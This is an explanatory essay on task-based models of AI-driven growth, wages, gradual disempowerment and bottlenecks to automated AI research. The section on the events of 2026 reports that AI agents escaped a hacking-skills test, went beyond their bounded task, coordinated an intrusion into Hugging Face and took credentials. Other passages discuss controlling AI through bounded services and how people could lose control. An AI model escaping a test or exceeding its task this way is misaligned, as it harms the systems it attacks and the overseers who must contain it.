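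Limited land and raw materials could slow this down, but how much depends on whether machines can substitute for them. In one of Trammell and Korinek's cases, the growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today, labour and land together receive about two thirds of income, so 1% progress gives 1.5% growth. If machines did all the work and land received 5%, the same progress would give 20% growth. This assumes that land's share stays at 5%. If land and minerals were bottlenecks, their share would rise as machines multiplied, until scarcity stopped growth. Trammell and Korinek think this is a distant problem, because people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

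### Two futures for wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and this level keeps rising. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always be left for people. If there is a limit, as the finite computing power of the brain suggests, machines will eventually do every task.

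| Scenario | Limit to complexity? | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Steady automation, as in the past | No | Rise with output |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | No | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Full automation in 20 years | Yes | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | Yes | Collapse after about 3 years |

Wages can collapse early because there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. At the start of the simulations, machines have 4.6 times the working capacity of people, so people supply about 18% of total capacity. While more than 18% of tasks need a person, human labour is scarce and earns more than a machine would for the same amount of work. Once that share falls below 18%, some workers compete directly with machines, and all wages fall to the machine's level, which is 36% of the starting wage with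 Korinek and Suh's numbers.

Automation reduces the work that needs people, while investment in more machines makes labour scarce again and the remaining work more valuable. Wages depend on which happens faster. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be and the supply of hard tasks thins out at a constant rate, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18%, wages collapse, although some tasks always remain. Moderately fast automation could therefore be better for workers than slow automation, even though machines take jobs sooner.

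The growth rates in these scenarios follow from a few assumptions. With steady automation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, so output grows by 0.01/(1 − 0.5), or 2% a year. After full automation, output grows by 18% a year, because Korinek and Suh assume that a machine produces 50% of its own value each year. Subtracting 10 percentage points for wear and 4 for people's impatience to consume leaves 36%, and people's preference for smooth consumption halves this to 18%. If a machine produced 30% of its value each year, growth would be 8%.

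Scarce resources make the outlook for wages much worse. When Korinek and Suh assign 10% of income to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even with steady automation, because investment runs into diminishing returns and can't keep up with automation. This result is more pessimistic than Trammell and Korinek's result for land because only automation improves technology in this version.

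Korinek and Suh assume that automation advances at a rate set outside the model. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI makes the rate depend on investment in chips and better algorithms, which together determine how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are. The digital workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth and automation change.

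The basic version of GATE probably makes the transition too fast, because a single well-meaning planner makes every investment decision and knows in advance what each investment will achieve. Real investors don't know which models will succeed, and they can't collect all the benefits of their discoveries. Epoch lets users add both of these limits to the model. It also acknowledges that GATE uses a fixed list of tasks and ignores shortages of training data. Such shortages could matter a great deal for physical work, because there is far less data on it than there is text. GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting when the transition will happen.

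### What the data from 2026 can show

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary greatly between surveys. In a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, Princeton (2026) reports that 78% of firms in his survey of executives use some form of AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share is about a fifth. Part of the gap probably comes from firm size, since larger firms use AI more and most American firms are very small.

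Executives in Bloom's survey gave small estimates of AI's effect on sales, both past and future. On average, they thought AI had added 0.24% over the previous three years, or 0.08% a year, close to Acemoglu's forecast for productivity. They expected it to add 2.25% over the next three years, or about 0.75% a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's forecast. Sales and productivity aren't the same thing, though, and executives may be too optimistic about a technology they have just bought. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, the share of firms reporting any effect on profits hadn't risen in a year, which gives some reason to doubt their expectations.

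Software provides the clearest evidence of weak links. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law would predict this if coding were about 36% of the work of producing a release and the rest took as long as before. The extra code may also have been less valuable, so the result doesn't measure how much other tasks hold programmers back. Still, it shows that forecasting output from the speed of one task would be misleading.

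Economists disagree about whether AI is visible in national statistics. According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation. Erik Brynjolfsson thought a take-off had become visible, because officials had cut their estimate of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing. Producing more with fewer workers raises output per worker, but firms can do that by buying more equipment as well as by using AI. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that output per worker and total factor productivity were moving in opposite directions, and that Federal Reserve researchers thought a lasting boom would be hard to recognise until later.

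Small effects today are weak evidence against explosive growth in the distant future. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will. Growth data are a better test of their faster simulation, which starts with growth of 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. American growth per person has averaged about 2%, so machines across the economy would have to start improving much faster for that forecast to come true.

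## Risks that need no intelligence explosion

AI could do serious harm even if it never causes explosive growth. In a task-based view, the danger depends on which tasks people give to machines, how well they check the results, and what happens to those who used to do the work.

### General ability without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes superintelligence as a collection of services, whereas many AI safety researchers have pictured a single agent that improves itself and pursues a goal. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing part of a spacecraft, with limited time and resources. One of the services is developing new services. A collection that can add whatever service people ask for is generally intelligent, even if no single system in it is.

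AI research fits this description too. One system could search for better model designs while others write benchmarks or design chips. Drexler accepts that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, but no system has to rewrite itself. The systems that do the research are separate from the products they develop, and people can test a product before anyone uses it.

This separation makes control easier. Developers can limit what each system knows, what it remembers between tasks and how much computing power it gets. They can ask one system for a plan and have others, trained differently, look for flaws in it. Drexler argues that basic research also needs less supervision than products do, because a better training method doesn't affect the outside world until someone applies it.

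Drexler thinks an AI service can have broad knowledge and still be safe. A superhuman translator might draw on extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still only translate. Bounded tasks also weaken the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power. A system that must finish a design by Friday at the lowest cost gains nothing from owning a data centre next year. If developers optimise it well, Drexler writes, it will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

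Services would still bring risks. Criminals could use them, companies could make more addictive products, and someone could order the kind of agent that Drexler considers unnecessary. He also warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent even though nobody designed them to.

### Whether competition favours unified agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AI. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he expects unified agents to outcompete services eventually. He argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply to Drexler, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. It is also more efficient to build an ability once if many services need it. Developers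 who insist on parts that people can understand may lose to developers who use training to optimize the structure.

Ngo concludes that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Competition could also lead companies to remove the people in charge. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep a human in the job. It might then combine its AI systems into a single system that makes the decisions and has an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

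Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Speed matters in missile defence and financial trading, so machines will take over many decisions there. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. If a company needs three years to build a factory, a week spent choosing between AI-written plans adds less than 1% to the total time. Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority because they will want to.

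This reply is good on speed but weaker on quality. A board that can't tell which plan is best adds nothing by choosing one, and if it always accepts the plan the AI recommends, the AI is in effect making the decision. The reply also doesn't settle whether unified agents work better than collections of services.

Large language models have strengthened Ngo's case on that point. Drexler reviews his predictions in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems, but one language model can translate, summarise and write code. He concedes that this makes general agents easier to build than he thought, and that people will probably build them. He still knows of no persuasive argument that they are more valuable than teams of task-focused agents.

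Businesses have since adopted something in between. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, points out that developers now combine many models and tools into workflows of limited tasks. But the model at each step is often general, and only its instructions and permissions keep it to its role. Safety then depends much more on what the system can access than on its capabilities.

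### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still be important. Their forecast depends on distinguishing between what a model can do, what products people build with it, and how people use those products.

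The examples below come from slides that Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, prepared on the same argument.

| Stage | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Research, data and compute |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable enough to use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning what the product is good for |
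| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changing organisations, habits and rules |

Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. A model might pass a law exam years before a law firm trusts it with a case, and the firm may then need several more years to change how it trains staff and charges clients. Similarly, factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan adds that tests of models don't show whether products are useful.

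Much of the harm AI can do depends on how people use it, which often isn't clear from what they ask a model to do. A friendly email about an unpaid bill, for example, could be meant for a real customer or be part of a fraud. The email provider is better placed to judge, because it can see who sent the message, where the links go and whether thousands of other people received it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer many defences spread across society (resilience) to attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands (nonproliferation).

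*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 update from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a model leaks, that protection is gone, whereas an attacker who faces many defences has to get past all of them. As with the four survival stories, though, having many defences helps much less if they can fail together, for example because a capable AI finds a weakness they share.

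Their earlier *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* corrects the common misreading that their thesis requires models to stop improving. The thesis is about the gap between a better model and its effects on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore found it strange that interest in their original essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025.

### The replies, and the events of 2026

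The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid progress, disputes six of the claims in *AI as Normal Technology* in its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These include that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Individuals started using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. But the low use of AI that firms reported in the Census Bureau's survey, and the gap between coding activity and software releases, fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account quite well.

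Slow adoption offers less protection from misuse. A hospital may spend five years deciding whether to trust an AI system, while a criminal group can try the same system on the day of its release and doesn't mind if it fails nine times in ten. In their 2026 update, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers accept their economics but not their view of safety, and explain that their argument about labour depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on resilience.

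Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. An incident in July 2026 tested the safety argument more directly.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. OpenAI later revealed that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

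The incident involved no customer or product, so a safety policy that starts when a company releases a product would have missed the danger. It also counts against relying on bounded tasks, because the agents were given a bounded task and went beyond it. Drexler argued that developers can prevent collusion by using diverse systems and restricting their communication. Platformer describes a swarm of agents that coordinated its attack, so those safeguards were either missing or inadequate.

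But the defence partly worked. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, also emphasises governance, and recommends using AI agents for defence while guarding against those agents overstepping their limits too.

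Narayanan and Kapoor seem right to treat adoption as a separate and often slow process, but "deployment" should include AI companies' internal use of their models. Otherwise, the defences will not cover the most capable systems when people understand them least.

### How people could lose influence gradually

People could also lose control when every AI does what its owner wants. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. The argument has five steps:

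1. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have few formal rights.
2. Machines become better or cheaper in these roles, and competition pushes each organisation to use them.
3. Organisations can then ignore people at little cost, so strikes and protests lose much of their force.
4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to lobby for more automation, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue finds it hard to refuse.
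5. Eventually, people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The third step could work through taxes. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate. If wages are 60% of income, workers provide 60% of its revenue, and a general strike would also stop most of the machines. If wages fall to 5% of income and the machines run by themselves, the government could let a strike continue for years.

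Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, where the government has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The comparison is useful but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most democracies because they vote.

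However, votes count only if someone enforces the result. Today, officials can refuse to falsify an election and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced both, voters would depend on whoever commands the machines. Established institutions might protect people for a long time after their work stops being valuable, but nobody has seen them survive when the population was not needed economically or militarily.

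The argument that people could lose control to AI doesn't require superintelligence. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that language models are unlikely to lead to human-level AI, but warns that automation could spread from assistants to whole companies and then to governments. It cites customer service systems that allow only a few kinds of request, make no exceptions and keep customers away from human staff. These systems are weak evidence of lost control, because frustrated customers can often switch to a competitor. The same treatment from a tax office would be stronger evidence, because taxpayers can't go elsewhere.

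### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is one overwhelming event, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

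The danger can grow much faster than any single harm. Suppose five independent protections would all have to fail before a cyberattack could cause a collapse, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is 0.001%. If each slowly becomes five times as likely to fail, that chance rises to about 3%, roughly 3,000 times as high. A regulator who looked at only one protection would see a worsening but seemingly manageable problem.

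Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen while the economy booms. In both cases, slow change helps only if people notice the damage while they can still repair it.

Suppose the people harmed by automation start with 70% of political influence, need 50% to pass a reform, and lose 3% of their remaining influence each year. They would fall below 50% in the twelfth year. They could still pass a reform that took ten years to agree on, but not one that took fifteen. In this example, a decade is enough time only if society starts work on the reform without waiting for proof.

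Past technological change offers some reassurance, because industrial workers eventually won shorter hours, safer workplaces and higher pay. But this took generations, and they succeeded partly by threatening to stop work. If AI made people's work unnecessary, they would lose one of the main tools used to correct earlier mistakes.

The risk also depends on whether each step of automation can be undone. A company that dislikes its new AI scheduling system can go back to the old one next month, but a tax office that stops training inspectors may need ten years to rebuild their expertise. Slow change therefore gives organisations more time to correct mistakes if they keep the staff and skills to reverse it.

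### Early evidence from young workers

Job losses are the easiest of these harms to measure. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They had put the gap at 13% a year earlier, in a study of payroll records called *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* In the new report, they found no widespread displacement of workers.

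A 19% gap can arise when young workers move between jobs, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. If 100 young workers are in exposed jobs and 100 are in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second, the groups then have 90 and 110 workers. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 18% below that in the others, though nobody is out of work. The gap also doesn't show whether the new jobs pay less or teach fewer skills.

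AI might not be the main cause. Many exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from home, and remote work could reduce the hiring of beginners. Beginners are harder to train when they rarely meet experienced colleagues, and a company used to remote staff might hire in a cheaper country. But in the 2025 study, the gap remained when the researchers left out occupations suited to remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work rather than assist with it, as we would expect if AI were responsible.

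Broader studies have found much smaller effects. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours by 2024. Both results could be right, because a company can keep its experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. That hardly changes the average worker's pay, but it matters a great deal to young people looking for work.

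The evidence justifies concern about young workers but doesn't show that AI has caused mass unemployment. A lasting fall in junior hiring could also make AI harder to control, because today's beginners would normally become the experts who check its work.

### Policies for gradual risks

If the danger builds up through everyday use, governments need to know how companies and public offices use AI. They could require reports of serious incidents, including those inside AI companies. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish as much as it did about the July attack. OpenAI voluntarily gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research access to information about the incident, and much of what outsiders know comes from their 91-page report. A company with more to hide might not have given them access.

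Governments could also track slower changes, such as labour's share of income or the share of benefit decisions that no person reviews. This would make it easier to act while people still have the influence to do so.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a test costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $50 million accident by four percentage points. The test prevents $2 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing, but a company that won't have to pay for the accident has no financial reason to do it. Liability works less well for accumulative harm. If thousands of companies each make public information slightly less reliable, courts can't easily decide how much each owes.

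Income support would help people whose work loses value, and taxes on the profits from automation could pay for it. Income support would protect their standard of living better than their influence, though, because a government that no longer needs its citizens could cut their payments. Giving people part ownership of machines might be somewhat safer, but they would still depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

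Governments can also reserve certain decisions for people even when machines are better at making them, an idea close to Susskind's moral limits. The best candidates are decisions that are hard to reverse or that determine who holds power, such as whether to use lethal force or how to run elections. Such rules have to apply to competitors too, because an organisation that keeps people in charge may otherwise lose to one that doesn't.

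Requiring a person's signature doesn't ensure human control, because an official who has only a minute for each AI recommendation will probably accept nearly all of them. An auditor could test whether the official has real control by secretly including some recommendations with known errors and counting how many the official accepts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about nonproliferation is compatible with most of these measures. They oppose extraordinary restrictions on AI itself, and as the legal review site Jotwell points out, their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could support the same measures, but would also want to limit the speed of AI progress, because liability rules and income support take years to introduce.

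## AI research as a set of tasks and its bottlenecks

Whether anyone needs to limit the speed of AI progress depends mostly on how much of AI R&D machines can take over. Like other work, AI R&D consists of many tasks, and AI is much better at some than at others.

| Task | Example | How easy the result is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Working on long documents instead of mathematics | Very hard: the team never learns what the other project would have achieved |
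| Designing experiments | Picking the training methods to compare and the size of the test models | Hard: a poor design can still give a clear-looking result |
| Writing code | Changing the training program | Mostly easy: tests catch most errors, though not the subtle ones |
| Running experiments | Starting the training runs and restarting those that crash | Easy: a run either finishes or doesn't |
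| Interpreting results | Judging whether a 2% gain in a small model will survive in a large one | Hard: only an expensive training run can show it |

AI has improved fastest at work whose results a computer can check, so it will probably take over coding and routine experiments well before it takes over choosing which questions to study. Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar pattern in the improvements AI finds. AI should help a lot with making finished models cheaper to run, because a quick test shows whether a change works. It should help less with new network designs, which may need a large training run to test.

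Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of the tasks that make up AI research. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over research. If research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Three doublings would reduce the human share of the work from half to about 3%.

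That is probably too fast. METR can use only tasks it can time and score, but real research includes many projects that last weeks or months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work, and three doublings still leave people doing 17% of the total work.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) bases its takeoff forecast on tasks. The framework assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. As they rise, AI can do more of the tasks in the economy and in R&D, and its work on chips and algorithms brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can enter their own assumptions.

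According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He predicted that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

A simple calculation shows how a figure like this can arise. Suppose the hardest tasks need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the tasks AI can do at the start. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and AI reaches the hardest tasks after 3.7 years. If automated research raises efficiency growth to tenfold a year, AI reaches them after 2.5 years. But if the hardest tasks need 100 million times as much effective compute, reaching them takes five years even at the faster pace.

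A task-based forecast therefore depends on how much harder the last tasks are, and on whether a bottleneck slows the growth of effective compute.

### More tasks or cheaper labour

One of the two ways automated research can stall in Tadepalli's model is that AI gets cheaper to run but remains unable to do some tasks, so the people doing them hold up everything else. How much this matters depends on how well one task can make up for another. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and research needs every task in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour makes research 10 times as productive. The increase is to about 370 times if the elasticity of substitution is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

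Alternatively, AI might learn to do more tasks but still need as much compute to run. A company with a fixed number of chips would then have to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and the total supply of human and machine labour would limit its research.

Tadepalli expresses progress in the range of tasks AI can do, and in how efficiently it runs, as returns to research. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and efficiency is lower in 80% of simulations. In this model, the cost of running AI is a bigger obstacle than the tasks it can't do, contrary to the weak-link argument. But estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold between sources, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

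### Compute for experiments

A company with a million automated researchers and no spare chips could plan experiments but not run them. Whether this shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have used far more compute per employee as a result. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

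But companies may have bought the extra chips because their models were growing. Researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the best current models to learn about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is not significantly different from zero.

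If labour and compute have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in research labour on the same chips raises research effort about 35-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and not at all when it is zero. If the elasticity is above 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires only that λ exceed β. If it is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

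Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training compute for only one company in 2024, so they assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Even the single figure is doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

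The first estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, though they describe the results as similar. A value below 1 technically makes compute a bottleneck, but at 0.89 with equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is more than 300 times today's level. Even at λ = 0.6, reaching that ceiling would make progress about 30 times as fast. So a compute bottleneck could rule out self-sustaining acceleration and still allow an intelligence explosion.

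Researchers can also use fewer chips by learning from smaller experiments, but people already do this, so a fixed reduction wouldn't remove the bottleneck. It would help much more if automated researchers kept getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave.

### The scale of training

Small experiments are a poor guide if the most valuable algorithms work best in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence that they do in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They were trying to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

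Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The transformer, the network design behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In experiments with models of different sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

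Extending this trend to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,400 times |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, the same years of progress might amount to only a factor of 20. If compute stopped growing, algorithms like these would therefore bring smaller gains. Researchers might also overlook them because they look unremarkable in small tests.

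Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100 unless T rises too. In this case, even a huge number of automated researchers couldn't keep improving AI with a fixed supply of chips. Compute may not keep growing as it has. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

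Cunningham and colleagues overstate Gundlach's results when they say these show "conclusively" that past progress favoured large models. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the 352-fold gain is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude of compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho's group looked for a similar effect in data on past models and found that it was small.

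Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, the future could be different. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think this might make rapid self-improvement possible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

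### Limits on parallel work

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers and chips a company has. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that duplicating a factory doubles production, while a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

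The Jones equation allows for duplicated effort but puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Six months of progress would then take about an hour, although many of the experiments behind it take much longer than an hour each.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort can't exceed what current tools can coordinate. Software that organises teams of AI agents is one such tool. Another is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. What happens after full automation depends on how fast these tools improve:

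- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, they don't hold research back, and the usual models apply.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

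High past returns to research are therefore not enough to show that automating research will lead to an intelligence explosion, though low returns would still be evidence against one.

Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. First, many computations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more training runs at once but don't shorten each run. Ord bases his minimum generation time on a similar delay. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating work.

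AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. Trammell accepts that this could greatly raise the limit, but if the number of copies keeps growing, they may eventually reach the higher limit too. Copies may also think too much alike. He suspects that quantum mechanics gained more from having both an Einstein and a Bohr than it would have from a hundred Einsteins. However, developers should eventually be able to make AI systems more varied.

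Trammell's argument is a convincing objection to the Jones equation at extreme speeds, but it is much less clear that the limit would matter early in an intelligence explosion. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

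### Data and research judgement

Better algorithms may not be enough if AI companies run short of good data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as removing poor web pages or building better practice problems. Removing bad data probably helps only once. Practice problems look more promising because AI could design more of them itself.

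AI can write and check mathematics problems quickly, but it may take years to find out whether medical or management advice was good. A shortage of data could therefore limit AI's usefulness in medicine and management without slowing AI research much.

Good research judgement saves chips and time. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments to find five improvements. A researcher who always knew which changes would work could find them with five experiments, a twentyfold reduction. An AI with poor judgement would mostly add to the queue of experiments waiting for chips.

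The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI's research ideas rated highly compared with people's, and another that found AI weak at both choosing research and carrying it out. Ratings of ideas are weak evidence, because an idea can sound good but fail when someone tries it.

Without better judgement, the gains from automated research could run out quickly. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples. AI can easily pick the low ones, but more copies of the same model won't help with apples that none of them can reach.

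But AI could also develop better judgement than any human researcher. Tadepalli's model treats this only as an efficiency gain on tasks AI already does, so it leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman judgement. This omission is serious because better judgement would ease the shortage of compute for experiments.

### Growth spurts

Because AI is better at some parts of research than others, its progress may come in spurts. Suppose making a model takes 100 units of compute, 50 for learning from text and 50 for practising on problems. Every six months, AI halves the compute needed for practice, but the compute needed for learning from text stays the same.

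| Time | Learning from text | Practice | Total | Gain in efficiency over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 6 months | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1 year | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 18 months | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 2 years | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% |

AI stays equally good at its part of the research, but its work matters less and less. Even if practice required no resources, the total would never fall below 50, so efficiency can at most double. The calculation resembles Amdahl's law, applied to the resources a model requires instead of the time research takes.

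If AI then also became able to halve the resources needed for learning from text, the total would fall from 53 to about 27 over the next six months, doubling efficiency. Progress could therefore speed up again after a slowdown, or slow down soon after a fast start.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that progress could also stall because some parts of AI development are already close to their limits. If the programs that run calculations on a chip use half of its capacity, for example, AI can at most double their efficiency, however good it becomes at writing them.

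### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise economic output. AI research can accelerate even if only the narrow abilities improve and AI doesn't become much more useful elsewhere.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third. The first doubling makes AI's legal advice 8% better, and each later doubling helps half as much as the one before. The advice then improves by 8% in the first year, 6% in the second and less than 2% in the third. Lawyers would think progress was slowing, even though AI research was speeding up.

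Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI can practise on such problems without needing people to judge its answers. The acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

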